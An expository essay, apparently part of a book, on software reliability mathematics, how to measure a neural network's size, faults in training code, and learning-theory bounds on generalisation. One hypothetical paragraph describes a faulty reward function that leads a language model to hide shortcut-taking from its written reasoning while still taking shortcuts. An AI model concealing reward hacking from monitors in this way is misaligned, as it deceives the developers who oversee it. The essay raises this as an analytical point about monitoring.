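The simplest models of software reliability make the failure rate proportional to the number of faults. Under these models, a program that fails ten times a month with 1,000 faults will fail five times a month with 500. McCall and colleagues describe several such models and note the objection that people find the easy faults first, so those that remain are harder to trigger and each contributes less to the failure rate.

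McCall and colleagues' figures show only a loose connection between reported faults and failures. Strategic systems, such as military command systems and communications switches, averaged 9 reported faults per thousand lines and failed in operation about 0.011 times an hour. Production systems, such as business software and scientific batch programs, averaged only 3.6 faults per thousand lines but failed 0.198 times an hour, 18 times as often. That factor is rough because operational failure rates were available for only some of the systems. McCall and colleagues think that critical systems get more formal testing, so their developers report more faults and leave fewer in the software. The lowest failure rate, 0.0007 an hour, belonged to a telephone switching program of over 2 million words of machine code.

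Edward Adams of IBM gave the best-known evidence in 1984, from the service records of nine IBM products. He estimated how long one customer would have to run a product, on average, before a given fault caused a failure. The middle column below gives the estimated share of one product's faults in each class. The last column follows from the other two, since a fault that causes a failure every 5 years accounts for a thousand times as many failures as one that does so every 5,000 years.

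| Average time for one fault to cause a failure | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,580 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 158 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 15.8 years | 2.1% | 12.8% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.0% |
| 1.58 years | 0.7% | 42.5% |

The three most active classes contain 4 per cent of the faults and cause 78 per cent of the failures. If the missile software's 10,000 faults had the same spread, it would fail about 104 times in a year of continuous running, or once every three and a half days. If programmers repaired the 400 most active faults, the rate would drop to about 23 failures a year, although 9,600 faults would remain. If they instead repaired the 8,080 least active faults, the rate would still be 98 failures a year. A fault count is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate without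 some idea of which faults are left.

Adams concluded for IBM that most of the benefit of repairing faults before customers encounter them comes from fixing a small number of very active ones, which turn up early in a product's life. He also concluded that once the code has had hundreds of months of use, a typical customer does better to wait for a problem and then have it repaired, partly because repairs introduce new errors.

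That advice makes sense for a company's computers but very little for a missile defence. Adams measured failure rates under ordinary use, where a fault that is triggered about once in 5,000 years is nearly harmless. The rate depends on both the fault and the inputs. A fault that needs an unusual combination of decoys might never cause a failure in peacetime, then cause one in battle because the enemy happens to send that combination or finds out about it. The IBM data therefore weaken the inference from faults to failures when a program's use is steady, but they are not much help when the use that matters is unlike anything before it.

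### A worst case from the number of faults

A fault count does put a limit on a program's average failure rate, if the program has been in use for long enough. *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) shows that a program that began with N faults has an average failure rate of at most N/(e·t) after a period of use t, where e is about 2.718.

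The reasoning is short. Take one fault that causes failures at a rate λ, and assume that programmers remove it the first time it does so. The chance that it has not yet caused a failure by time t is e^(−λt). Its expected contribution to the failure rate at that time is its rate multiplied by the chance that it is still there:

λ × e^(−λt)

Suppose that t is 1,000 hours. A fault that causes a failure every hour is almost certainly gone, so it contributes very little. A fault that causes a failure every million hours is almost certainly still there, but it contributes only about 0.000001 failures an hour. The derivative of the contribution, λe^(−λt), with respect to λ is e^(−λt) × (1 − λt), which is zero when λ = 1/t, so the worst fault is one that would cause a failure every 1,000 hours on average. It contributes 1/(e·t), or about 0.00037 failures an hour, so the total for a program with N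 faults cannot exceed N/(e·t).

For 10,000 faults to guarantee a rate of no more than one failure per thousand hours, t has to be 10,000 × 1,000 / 2.718, or about 3.7 million hours. A single copy would have to run for 420 years, while a thousand copies would take about five months, as long as users reported every failure and programmers immediately repaired the fault in every copy. Widely used software can build up hours this quickly, but a defence system can't if it will be used in only one battle.

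This bound is pessimistic because the failure rate reaches it only if all 10,000 faults have exactly the worst rate for the moment in question. With the spread of rates in the IBM table, the expected failure rate after 420 years of use would be about 4 a year, while the bound allows nearly 9. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield cite earlier evidence that fault rates follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve, and use that distribution to derive a less pessimistic bound.

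The guarantee depends on conditions that may not hold. A repair that introduces a new fault breaks the simple version of the proof, because the new fault has had no time to cause a failure. If the program is put to a different kind of use, its earlier hours of operation may be no evidence of its reliability. Someone also has to estimate N, which brings back all the difficulties with fault densities.

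If fault density is constant, the use needed for a given guarantee is directly proportional to program size, so a program of 50,000 lines needs a two-hundredth of the use that a program of 10 million lines needs. Learning theory has bounds of a similar form, in which a network's capacity plays the part of N. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, extend the bound to the chance of getting through a further period without a failure. With 10,000 faults and 10,000 hours of earlier use, the chance of a failure during a half-hour battle would be at most about 17 per cent. That would be respectable, but the missile defence would have had to go through 20,000 nuclear attacks to build up 10,000 hours of relevant use.

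### Tests that take no account of size

A program's developers can skip the fault count altogether and simply run the program many times on typical inputs. Suppose that it fails on a proportion p of the inputs it will meet in use, and that testers draw n inputs at random from the same source. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If this chance is below 1 per cent and the program does pass every test, the testers can say with 99 per cent confidence that its failure probability is less than p. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.01 gives

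n = ln(100)/p ≈ 4.6/p

About 4,600 tests without a failure are enough to support a claim that the failure probability is at most one in a thousand, and 4.6 million are enough for one in a million. The calculation does not depend on size, so it is the same for ten lines of code and 10 million, and for a neural network with nine parameters and one with billions.

The same formula works for continuous running, with hours in place of tests. Showing a rate below one failure per thousand hours takes about 4,600 hours without a failure, 800 times less than the 3.7 million hours in the calculation with 10,000 faults. The gap exists because the N/(e·t) bound is a forecast that can be made on the day of release, without knowing how the program will behave. In the worst case it covers, users would meet about 6,300 failures during those 3.7 million hours. A program that has run for 4,600 hours without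 a failure has shown that it is not in that worst case, even if it contains 10,000 faults. Size is a reason for doubt before any testing, but a long enough record without failures overrides it.

One IBM device controller, developed using mathematical checking and statistical testing, ran for two years at over 300 customer sites without an error. If it ran continuously, it accumulated about 5.3 million hours of operation. That would support a failure rate below about one per million hours, regardless of the program's length.

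The formula has demanding conditions, though. Somebody must be able to tell whether the result of every test was right. If a test fails and programmers change the program, a strict reading of the mathematics requires the count to start again from zero. Above all, the tests must resemble actual use. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, work out how much the claim must be weakened when the mix of inputs in operation differs from the mix in testing.

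Suppose that a system passes 4,603 tests, enough to show with 99 per cent confidence that its failure probability is at most one in a thousand, and that 46 of those tests (1 per cent) used a rare kind of input. A fault that caused failures on 9.5 per cent of rare inputs would have had a 1 per cent chance of going undetected in those 46 tests, so the testers cannot rule it out at 99 per cent confidence. If rare inputs later made up half of all inputs, this fault would cause a failure nearly 5 per cent of the time, about 48 times the rate that the tests seemed to establish. If the tests had included no rare inputs, they would have provided no evidence about how the system handles them.

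Even realistic testing cannot practically demonstrate very low failure rates. A common target for the most critical systems on airliners is one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. Under the formula, showing that a system meets this target takes 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or about 525,000 years for one copy and 525 years for a thousand copies. Knowing that the program has only one fault does not help much, because the N/(e·t) bound still requires about 42,000 years of use.

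The reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini came to a similar conclusion in 1993 by a different method. If someone starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every possible rate as equally plausible, then T hours without a failure make high rates implausible, and the chance of a further t hours without one is T/(T + t). So a program that has run for a year without failing has, on this evidence alone, an even chance of running for another year without failing. To have good grounds for expecting a billion hours without failure, one needs either several billion hours of failure-free experience or strong evidence from the way the program was built or from proof.

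Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, argued in the same year that duplication does not solve the problem. A designer might have several teams write the same program separately and use the majority output, so that each version needs only a modest failure rate. But a modest rate is enough only if the versions fail independently, and showing that they do, at the level required, takes about as much testing as showing the reliability of the whole system. By this argument, the experiments that the Eastport panel wanted on separate programming teams could have exposed shared mistakes, but could not have shown that such mistakes were rare enough to meet targets as strict as an airliner's.

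The critics of missile defence did not need such a strict target. Both sides accepted that 10 million lines of software would almost certainly have contained thousands of faults. That does not mean the software would have failed, because most faults in most programs hardly ever have any effect. Supporters of the defence could have made that reply to Ralston but not to Parnas, because it relies on records of ordinary use. To show with 99 per cent confidence that the chance of a catastrophic software failure was below one in ten, they would have needed 44 realistic attacks in a row without such a failure, whether the program had 10 million lines or 50,000.

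## Which part of a trained network is the program

Applying the size argument to a neural network first requires deciding what to measure. For the missile software, the obvious choice was the text that programmers would write. A trained network has parameters, training code and training data, and their sizes can differ by factors of thousands or millions. Some people look at the parameters and see something far too large for anyone to understand, while others look at the code and see a short program.

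### Billions of numbers or a few hundred lines

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that AI far more capable than people would threaten human survival, count parameters. *A Full Description of an LLM*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024. It calls the model's 405 billion parameters "inscrutable" and the code that people wrote to run it "vastly tinier". Reciting the parameters at 150 a minute, without a break, would take 5,133 years. Soares spent about two minutes reading out the first 32 of the 16,384 numbers that stand for the word "right", and did not expect to understand any more after reading out the rest.

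Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, draws a similar contrast in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to. Researchers who look inside a language model find "vast matrices of billions of numbers" and cannot say precisely why it produced one word rather than another. Amodei repeats his colleague Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

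Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has spent years shortening the code for language models. Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) is "a single file of 200 lines of pure Python" that trains and runs a small language model. The model learns from a list of people's names to make up new ones. Karpathy describes the file as the complete algorithm and adds that "Everything else is just efficiency." Karpathy's *nanochat*, released in 2025, covers the whole route from raw text to a chatbot on a web page in 8,304 lines, which Simon Willison (2025) notes are mostly Python with a little Rust. The largest model Karpathy trained with it has 1.9 billion parameters and cost about $800.

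Yudkowsky and Soares accept in *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?* that the basic algorithm of these models is simple, and Karpathy wrote in *Software 2.0* (2017) that large networks work well but "it's very hard to tell how". They do not disagree much about the facts, but they disagree about whether to put the parameter count or the length of the training code into the size argument. Neither number fits it well. The argument assumes that programmers make mistakes in proportion to how much they write, which does not apply to parameters because people did not write them. It does apply to the training code, but code without a single mistake may still produce a network that behaves badly.

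A parameter count is also a strange measure of design, because a few decisions can produce any count. Llama represents each token by 16,384 numbers and has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so it needs a table of 16,384 × 128,256 = 2.1 billion parameters to look tokens up. A second table of the same size turns its final result into a prediction. Between the two tables it has 126 layers with identical structure. Each layer has about 570 million parameters in the part that relates tokens to one another, called attention, and 3 × 16,384 × 53,248 = 2,617 million in the part that then processes each token separately. The total is

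2 × 2.1 + 126 × 3.19 ≈ 406 billion

which follows from about half a dozen whole numbers that Meta's engineers chose. If they had typed 252 instead of 126, the count would have nearly doubled and the code would have been no longer. In a later version of *nanochat*, Karpathy describes the number of layers as the "one single complexity dial".

People can disagree about how many parameters a network has, as they do about lines of code. According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), one open project is training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which only 23 billion are active at a time. The model is larger than Llama by the first count and about a seventeenth of its size by the second.

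Yudkowsky and Soares mainly object that the numbers in language models are unexplained, not that there are so many. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they compare these models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue also contained many numbers, but its engineers could have explained every one because they had put each there for a reason. A comment under the forum post *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* similarly groups the Linux kernel with planes and bridges, since engineers can readily answer questions about why it behaves as it does, and trained models with plant cultivars and most drugs. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines, several times the Fletcher estimate for missile defence, so if people can explain it, the dividing line is not size.

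### Parnas on programs that learn

In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Parnas warned against trusting AI programs, but not because of their size. He objected to heuristics, which are rules based on experience and not supported by theory. An early thesis at his university had defined a heuristic program as one that "does not always get the right answer". Parnas counted machine learning as heuristic because the experience it relies on may be incomplete or biased, and because it may fail in unusual situations.

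Parnas's examples are tiny by today's standards. Around 1964 a fellow student, Robert Dupchak, built a small box that played penny matching, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match and the other if they differ. The box consistently beat the students. It stored its opponent's past moves and predicted that the patterns would repeat, so anybody who knew how it worked could defeat it. Parnas thought it would be dangerous to depend on such a program in a serious application, although it was about as small as a learning program can be. He also describes a program from a 1967 thesis that answered questions about drawings. When he tried it, he kept finding inputs that made it fail. The thesis supervisor, Herbert Simon, replied that nobody had designed the system for "antagonistic users", but those are the only users a missile defence would have had.

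In *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, Parnas replied to a reader's letter by restating his concern about programs "designed by AI methods, rather than based on solid mathematical models". By this standard, a learned program with nine parameters is as suspect as one with 405 billion.

Parts of the article are out of date. Parnas wrote that neural networks could perform simple tasks, that conventional programs were generally more efficient, and that character recognition remained unsolved. His case for distrust depends instead on a strict rule: "We cannot trust a device unless we know how it works." That goes further than his argument in 1985, when he accepted that programs can become trustworthy through use and repair. It is also hard to reconcile with the mathematics of testing, in which 4,600 realistic trials without a failure support the same claim however the program was made.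 His point about unusual situations is stronger, because trials provide little evidence about inputs unlike those tested, and nobody can read a learned program to find out how it would handle them.

### What goes into a model

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes nearly everything that goes into its Olmo models, so their inputs can be listed. The table compares the larger model described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) with Karpathy's two programs. The sizes are based on 4.8 characters of text per token (Karpathy's figure for nanochat) and two bytes per parameter.

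| | microgpt | nanochat (largest model) | Olmo 3 (larger model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | 200 lines | 8,304 lines | seven repositories, including data preparation and testing |
| Training data | 1,000 names | 38 billion tokens | about 5.7 trillion tokens |
| Parameters | 4,192 | 1.9 billion | 32 billion |
| Size of the data as text | at most 16 kilobytes | 182 gigabytes | 27 terabytes |
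| Size of the parameters | 8 kilobytes | 3.8 gigabytes | 64 gigabytes |

The short line counts leave out most of the software that training needs. The file specifying nanochat's outside packages is 2,004 lines long, not counting the packages' own code. PyTorch, the package that handles backpropagation, has well over a million lines. Karpathy's microgpt does its own backpropagation in a few dozen lines and needs only Python, but it handles one number at a time. A programmer who posts as chanjoongx made it about 250 times faster by deriving the gradients by hand and using a numerical library. Nobody could train a model of Olmo's size without such libraries, even if in principle they only speed up a calculation that a short program defines.

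Olmo 3 also needed software to remove duplicates from trillions of tokens, turn academic PDFs into plain text, and measure the results. After a model has learnt to predict text, its developers train it further on sample answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. They may then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program called a reward function scores the attempt, and training shifts the parameters towards attempts with higher scores. For a mathematics problem, the reward function can compare the model's answer with a known one. For a programming task, it has to run the model's code, so somebody must also build an environment where that code can run safely. A 200-line program includes none of this. If another network does the scoring, which is common for open-ended conversation, that network's parameters become an ingredient too.

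Even at this scale, parameters, training data and code need not grow together. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 code repositories for a pair of Swiss models built with much the same software. The smaller model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 19 trillion tokens, while the larger has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 17 trillion.

### How short a description of a network can be

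Since the three ingredients come in different units, description length is the natural way to compare them. Somebody who already has the training data can describe the network by the training code and the seed, a number from which the computer generates all the random starting values. Taking the programming language and its libraries as given, that means

description of the network, given the data ≤ code + seed

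The seed in microgpt is 42, so anyone who runs the file on the same names, with the same version of Python on the same kind of computer, should get exactly the same 4,192 parameters. For nanochat, 334 kilobytes of code and a few bytes of seed take the place of 3.8 gigabytes of parameters, a reduction by a factor of about 11,000.

It is tempting to conclude that the network is really a program of 8,304 lines and deserves as much trust as one. But somebody who does not have the data needs a description that includes them:

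description of the network ≤ code + seed + data

Nanochat's training data are 48 times as large as its parameters, and would still be nearly five times as large if compression shrank the text to a tenth of its size. For Olmo 3 the ratio before compression is about 430. In both cases the parameter file is a much shorter description of the network than the code and data that produced it, so counting the code and data instead doesn't give a smaller program. Karpathy's rule of thumb for nanochat gives the same ratio of 48 at any scale, because it calls for 20 tokens per parameter, which at 4.8 characters per token is 96 bytes of text for each two-byte parameter.

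For a very small network, the training code and data can be a shorter description of the exact parameters than the parameters themselves. The training run in microgpt uses only 1,000 names of at most 15 letters, which fit into 16 kilobytes, and the code takes up roughly 10. The parameters take up 33.5 kilobytes, because Python stores each one in eight bytes. Rounding them to two bytes each shrinks them to about 8 kilobytes, which is shorter than the code and names but describes a slightly different network. How much rounding a network tolerates matters a good deal when people use description length to bound its errors on new data, and those bounds do not allow an encoding that relies on the training data.

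The network is therefore simple only relative to its data, and whatever it contains beyond the code and the seed came from that data. This is less reassuring because nobody knows the data. Llama was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, reading them aloud at 150 words a minute would take roughly 148,000 years, 29 times as long as reciting the parameters. A reader could understand most of the sentences, as Soares could not with the parameters, but even understanding every sentence separately would not show what the network had learned from them.

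A short description can also take a great deal of computation to expand. Training Llama took about 38 septillion arithmetic operations (38 followed by 24 zeros), and getting the parameters from the code and data requires carrying out those operations. The blogger segyges points out in *do we understand how neural networks* that nobody can tell from the training code what poem the network will write, so people find out by asking it for one.

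### Training as compiling

Karpathy's 2017 essay instead treats a network's dataset and architecture, meaning the arrangement of units and layers before training, as its source code. Training is then the compiler, and the finished network is the machine code, which people rarely read. To change the network's behaviour, developers add, remove or relabel examples and train again rather than edit the parameters.

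If the training data is a network's source code and the parameters are its machine code, then 10 million lines of missile software should be compared with the dataset, not with 405 billion parameters. The dataset is larger than the parameter count, but most of its text comes from people who were writing for other purposes and didn't know it would be used to train a network.

The comparison breaks down because a dataset specifies less than source code does. A programming language's rules define what each line means, so anyone can use them to show that a compiler is wrong if it turns `year % 4` into a division by five. A dataset gives the right answers only for the examples in it. The four examples of "exclusive or" cover every possible input, but for nearly any other task, two networks can fit all the examples and disagree about a new input, and no rule establishes that one of them is the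 correct translation of the data.

A programmer can also usually trace a machine instruction back to the line of source code that produced it, but no parameter comes from a single training example. In the nine-parameter network, a training step on one example changed seven of the nine values, and the next example would have changed some of them again.

Programmers edit ordinary source code to change how a program behaves, and they read it to find out how the program behaves. A dataset serves only the first purpose. This partly settles Karpathy's disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares, who write that even if Meta had released Llama's data and training program, there would still be "no human-comprehensible source". Karpathy is right that networks have something developers edit, but as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, editing it is not the same as understanding the result.

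Compiling the same source twice normally gives the same program, but repeating a training run often gives a different network, partly because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. When many processors compute parts of a gradient, the order of addition can vary between runs, and each tiny difference affects all later steps. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this slows training somewhat. Karpathy promises only "~identical results" from training nanochat on one processor instead of eight.

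In large projects, accidents and human choices also affect the trained network. The Olmo 3 run lasted about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors. Ettinger and colleagues report that it had to resume after crashes, that they made two parallel runs at one stage and merged the resulting models, and that they repeated the later stages with different settings. Recording which run somebody picked takes very little space (one out of 16 needs four bits), but recording every rounding accident could take a great deal. The few hundred kilobytes therefore describe a network much like the published one, but not necessarily its exact parameters. A program's test record usually still applies after recompiling, since it is the same program, but a retrained network is a new object, and somebody would have to show that its predecessor's record applies to it.

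### One wrong line

Short training code should at least contain few faults. At one fault per thousand lines, the Bell Laboratories figure for new telephone software, nanochat would have about eight and microgpt probably none. But a fault in training code can reach much further than one in an ordinary program. Consider this line from microgpt, which picks out a letter and the letter that the network should predict after it:

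```
token_id, target_id = tokens[pos_id], tokens[pos_id + 1]
```

Given the "e" in the name "emma", the network should predict "m". If a programmer forgets the `+ 1`, the target becomes the letter that the network has just received, so training teaches it to copy. The program still finishes without an error message. The loss falls further than it would in a correct run, because copying a letter is much easier than guessing the next one, and somebody who watched only the loss would think that training had gone unusually well. When the program then generates 20 names, it starts each one with the marker that stands for both the beginning and the end of a name. The network predicts the same marker again, which ends the name, so the program prints 20 blanks.

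The faulty leap-year test gives wrong answers only for 2100 and a few other years. The missing `+ 1` changes essentially every parameter, so it affects every output. In Edward Adams's data on IBM products, most faults were in code that customers' inputs hardly ever reached. Training code has little code of that kind, because every training step runs nearly all of it.

A fault that produces blanks is easy to notice, but many are less obvious. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2020), by Nargiz Humbatova and colleagues, is an early catalogue based on 1,059 code changes, bug reports and programmers' questions, and on interviews with 20 practitioners. Some of the faults stop the program at once, as when two grids of numbers have incompatible shapes. Others, such as an unsuitable loss function or badly prepared data, can leave it running but make the network worse. Developers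 wrote most of the software it covers for much smaller networks than today's, so the catalogue is better evidence of what kinds of fault exist than of how common each one is now.

A fault in a reward function could be even harder to notice. Suppose developers penalise a language model for taking shortcuts, and one wrong line also applies the penalty to the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Training would then discourage the model from mentioning shortcuts, but the model might still take just as many. Developers who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would see an improvement, much as the missing `+ 1` improves the loss. The program would not crash, and a user who saw only the final answers would be unlikely to notice.

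A system can also fail when its parameters are correct. In October 2025, a developer who posts as HarleyCooper (2025) reported that a published copy of a nanochat model was producing gibberish. The files that convert text into numbered tokens no longer matched the parameters, so the network received the wrong numbers for the words.

Anthropic had a larger problem of this kind in August and September 2025, which it explained in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The faults were in the software that serves its models to users, not in the parameters. One sent some requests to servers with the wrong configuration, and in the worst hour it affected 16 per cent of requests to one model. Another occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. The third came from a compiler bug. To save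 time, the serving software used an approximate method of finding the most probable next tokens, and for some combinations of settings the compiled version returned the wrong ones. By Karpathy's description that method was "just efficiency", and a count of the model's parameters or its training code would not have included it.

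## What parameter counts say about errors on new data

Learning theory, the mathematics of drawing conclusions from examples, once had its own argument about size. A network with too many parameters for its training data could fit that data by coincidence, so a good score on it would be no reason to expect good answers on new data. This argument is more exact than any in the missile debate, so it is easier to see where it fails.

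### What a line can separate

The simplest network with two inputs is a single unit that outputs yes or no. Its two weights and its bias define a straight line in the plane, and it outputs yes for points on one side and no for points on the other. Three points that are not on one straight line can be labelled yes or no in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, and for each of these there is a line that produces it. The unit can therefore fit any labels on the three points, so a perfect fit to them is no evidence that it has found a pattern.

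Four points have 16 labellings, and moving a line around cannot produce all of them. If the points are the corners of a square, no line can separate the labels when opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ, as in the "exclusive or" task. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate the inner point from the outer three.

The capacity of a class of models is, roughly, how many different patterns it could fit. For yes-or-no answers, the standard measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that can be arranged so that the class can produce every labelling of them. Lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, the same as their number of parameters. A single unit with n inputs has n + 1 parameters and a VC dimension of n + 1.

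When there are many more points than the VC dimension, the class can produce only a small share of the possible labellings. If no three points lie in a row, a line can produce 14 of the 16 labellings of four points, 92 of the 1,024 labellings of ten points, and 382 of the roughly one million labellings of 20. If somebody labelled 20 points by tossing a coin, the chance that some line could separate the two groups would be about 1 in 2,700. So if a line separates 20 labelled points, the labels probably depend on where the points are.

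### Ten examples per weight

Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, extended this kind of counting to networks of yes-or-no units. (The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization sponsored the centre where Eric Baum did the research.) For a network with N units and W weights, counting biases as weights, they showed that the VC dimension is at most 2W × log₂(eN), so it grows only slightly faster than the number of weights. They then proved a guarantee. Let ε be the error rate that the user will tolerate, and suppose that the network gets all but a fraction ε/2 of its m training examples right. If

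m ≥ (32W/ε) × ln(32N/ε)

then the network will almost certainly get all but a fraction ε of new examples right, provided they come from the same source.

Baum and Haussler also proved a partial converse for networks with one hidden layer. Any training method that uses fewer than roughly W/ε examples will sometimes fail on some tasks that the network could in principle perform. If we ignore the constants and the logarithm, both results give about W/ε examples. At 10 per cent error, that is ten examples per weight, a rule of thumb that the engineer Bernard Widrow had already suggested.

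A network with 100 billion parameters and a tolerated error of 10 per cent would need

100 billion / 0.1 = 1 trillion examples.

With a million units, the full formula gives about 630 trillion training examples, although Baum and Haussler thought their constant of 32 was certainly too high. Today's language models come close to meeting the rule of thumb. Llama had nearly 40 training tokens per parameter, nanochat had 20, and the larger Olmo 3 model had about 180, so all three would have enough data if every token counted as a separate example. Image networks, which learn from much smaller collections, did not meet the rule.

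### Networks that memorise noise

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained networks on CIFAR10, a collection with 50,000 small training images in ten classes. One network, a small version of the Inception design, had 1,649,402 parameters. Ten examples per parameter, the ratio for 10 per cent error, would be about 16 million images. Trained on 50,000, the network correctly classified every training image and 86 to 89 per cent of new images, depending on the training settings.

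They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same network again with the same settings. It again matched every training label, but on new images it scored 9.78 per cent, about what guessing among ten classes gives. Training took longer by only a small constant factor.

The network was the same size in both cases, so any limit on its error that depends only on size must hold for both. In the second case, the difference between training error and error on new images was 90 percentage points, and a limit loose enough to allow that is almost useless for the first. Size also did not separate good designs from bad ones. A plainer network with 1,735,178 parameters, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, also fitted the real training labels perfectly but classified only 52 to 53 per cent of new images correctly.

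These experiments do not contradict Baum and Haussler's theorem. Its guarantee covers every possible source of examples, including sources with random labels, and a network trained on too little data loses the guarantee but may still do well. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn make the same point about the classical theory as a whole in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026). The theory remains true, but it cannot explain why these networks work because its conditions do not hold for them.

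### The second descent

According to classical statistics, as a model gains parameters, its error on new data should fall while it picks up real patterns, then rise as it begins to fit noise, which gives a U-shaped curve. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended the curve past the point where a model has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. Error peaked at that point and then fell again, often below the bottom of the U, a pattern they called double descent.

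One network learned from 4,000 images of handwritten digits and had ten outputs. The turning point came at about 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. In another experiment, with 10,000 images and a simpler type of model, the version with 10,000 adjustable features fit the training data exactly but was useless for classifying new digits. Versions with many more features classified new digits better than any small version.

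A small example shows how extra parameters can help. Suppose a model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, and the only training example has the target 1. If its only input number is 0.1, the weight has to be 10. A new case with the input 0.6 then gets the answer 6, which is probably absurd. Now give the model a second input, which is 1 in both cases. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit the training example exactly, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is about 0.10 and 0.99. With these weights, the new case gets 1.05. The numbers were picked for convenience, but the mechanism is the one that Belkin and colleagues propose. At the peak, only one set of weights fits the data, and beyond it training can settle on a fit with small weights. In models like this one, ordinary training from weights of zero finds the fit with the smallest sum of squares, even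 though the training objective doesn't include keeping the weights small.

In *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar re-examined the experiments in which Belkin and colleagues had found double descent outside neural networks. One experiment used decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests until they reach a "leaf" with an answer. Belkin and colleagues had grown a single tree until it could use no more leaves, then added more trees and averaged their predictions. Curth and colleagues showed that each way of adding parameters gives an ordinary error curve by itself, and that the second descent starts wherever the experimenter switches from one to the other. By switching earlier, they could move the peak or remove it.

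Their analysis of linear regression, the type of model in the tiny example, is subtler because there is no visible switch. With more features than training examples, the data determine only as many combinations of weights as there are examples. Further features improve those combinations but do not increase the number the model fits. When Curth and colleagues plotted error against an effective number of parameters, which stops rising at that point, the curves became U-shaped again. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the study does not cover deep networks.

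Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reports something similar for an image network of increasing width. Wilson measures the number of directions in which changing the trained parameters noticeably raises the loss. This number rises until the network can fit the training data, then falls along with the error on new images. Wilson also traces double descent back to at least 1989, the year Baum and Haussler's result appeared. The common problem in these studies is the raw parameter count, which Wilson calls "a poor proxy for model complexity".

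### Counting bits instead

A parameter count can also greatly understate how flexible a model is. For example, a model with one parameter, α, might answer yes when sin(αx) is positive. Its VC dimension is infinite, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, because for any number of suitably placed points, some value of α produces each possible labelling. There are 2^1,000 ways to label 1,000 points, so α needs at least 1,000 bits to be able to produce them all. A count of bits includes this information, but a parameter count leaves it out.

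The modern bounds therefore use description length, and the simplest of them takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose that the loss on each example is between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Take a network that somebody chose before seeing any examples, and test it on m independent examples. By a standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding, the chance that its average loss on them is lower than its true average by g or more is at most

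e^(−2mg²)

Training breaks the condition that the network came first, because it picks a network precisely for doing well on the examples. To allow for this, fix in advance a way of writing networks down in b bits. At most 2^b networks can be written this way, so the chance that any of them is as lucky as that is at most

2^b × e^(−2mg²)

Set this equal to δ, the risk of being wrong that one is prepared to accept, and solve for g:

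g = √((b × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

With probability at least 1 − δ, no network in the collection has a true error more than g above its training error. This holds for the network chosen in training, whatever the training method. The result is called an Occam bound, after the principle that simpler explanations are preferable.

For example, the nine-parameter network with 4 bits per parameter takes up 36 bits. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.12. For a network chosen in advance it would be 0.05, and the difference is the price of choosing among 69 billion possible networks after seeing the data. For 70 billion parameters at 4 bits each and 15 trillion examples, b is 280 billion and the gap is at most

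√(280 billion × 0.693 / 30 trillion) ≈ 0.08

The δ term is too small to affect this. If such a network were wrong on 30 per cent of its training examples, it would be wrong on at most about 38 per cent of new ones.

Wilson uses a version in which different networks can have codes of different lengths. A network with a b-bit code gets a share 2^−b of the permitted risk δ, and the shares add up to no more than δ as long as no code is the beginning of another. The formula stays the same, but b is now the length of the code for the network that training produced, so the bound no longer depends on what else the architecture could have learned. Anyone can compute such a bound by training a network, compressing it, and putting the file size and the training error into the formula.

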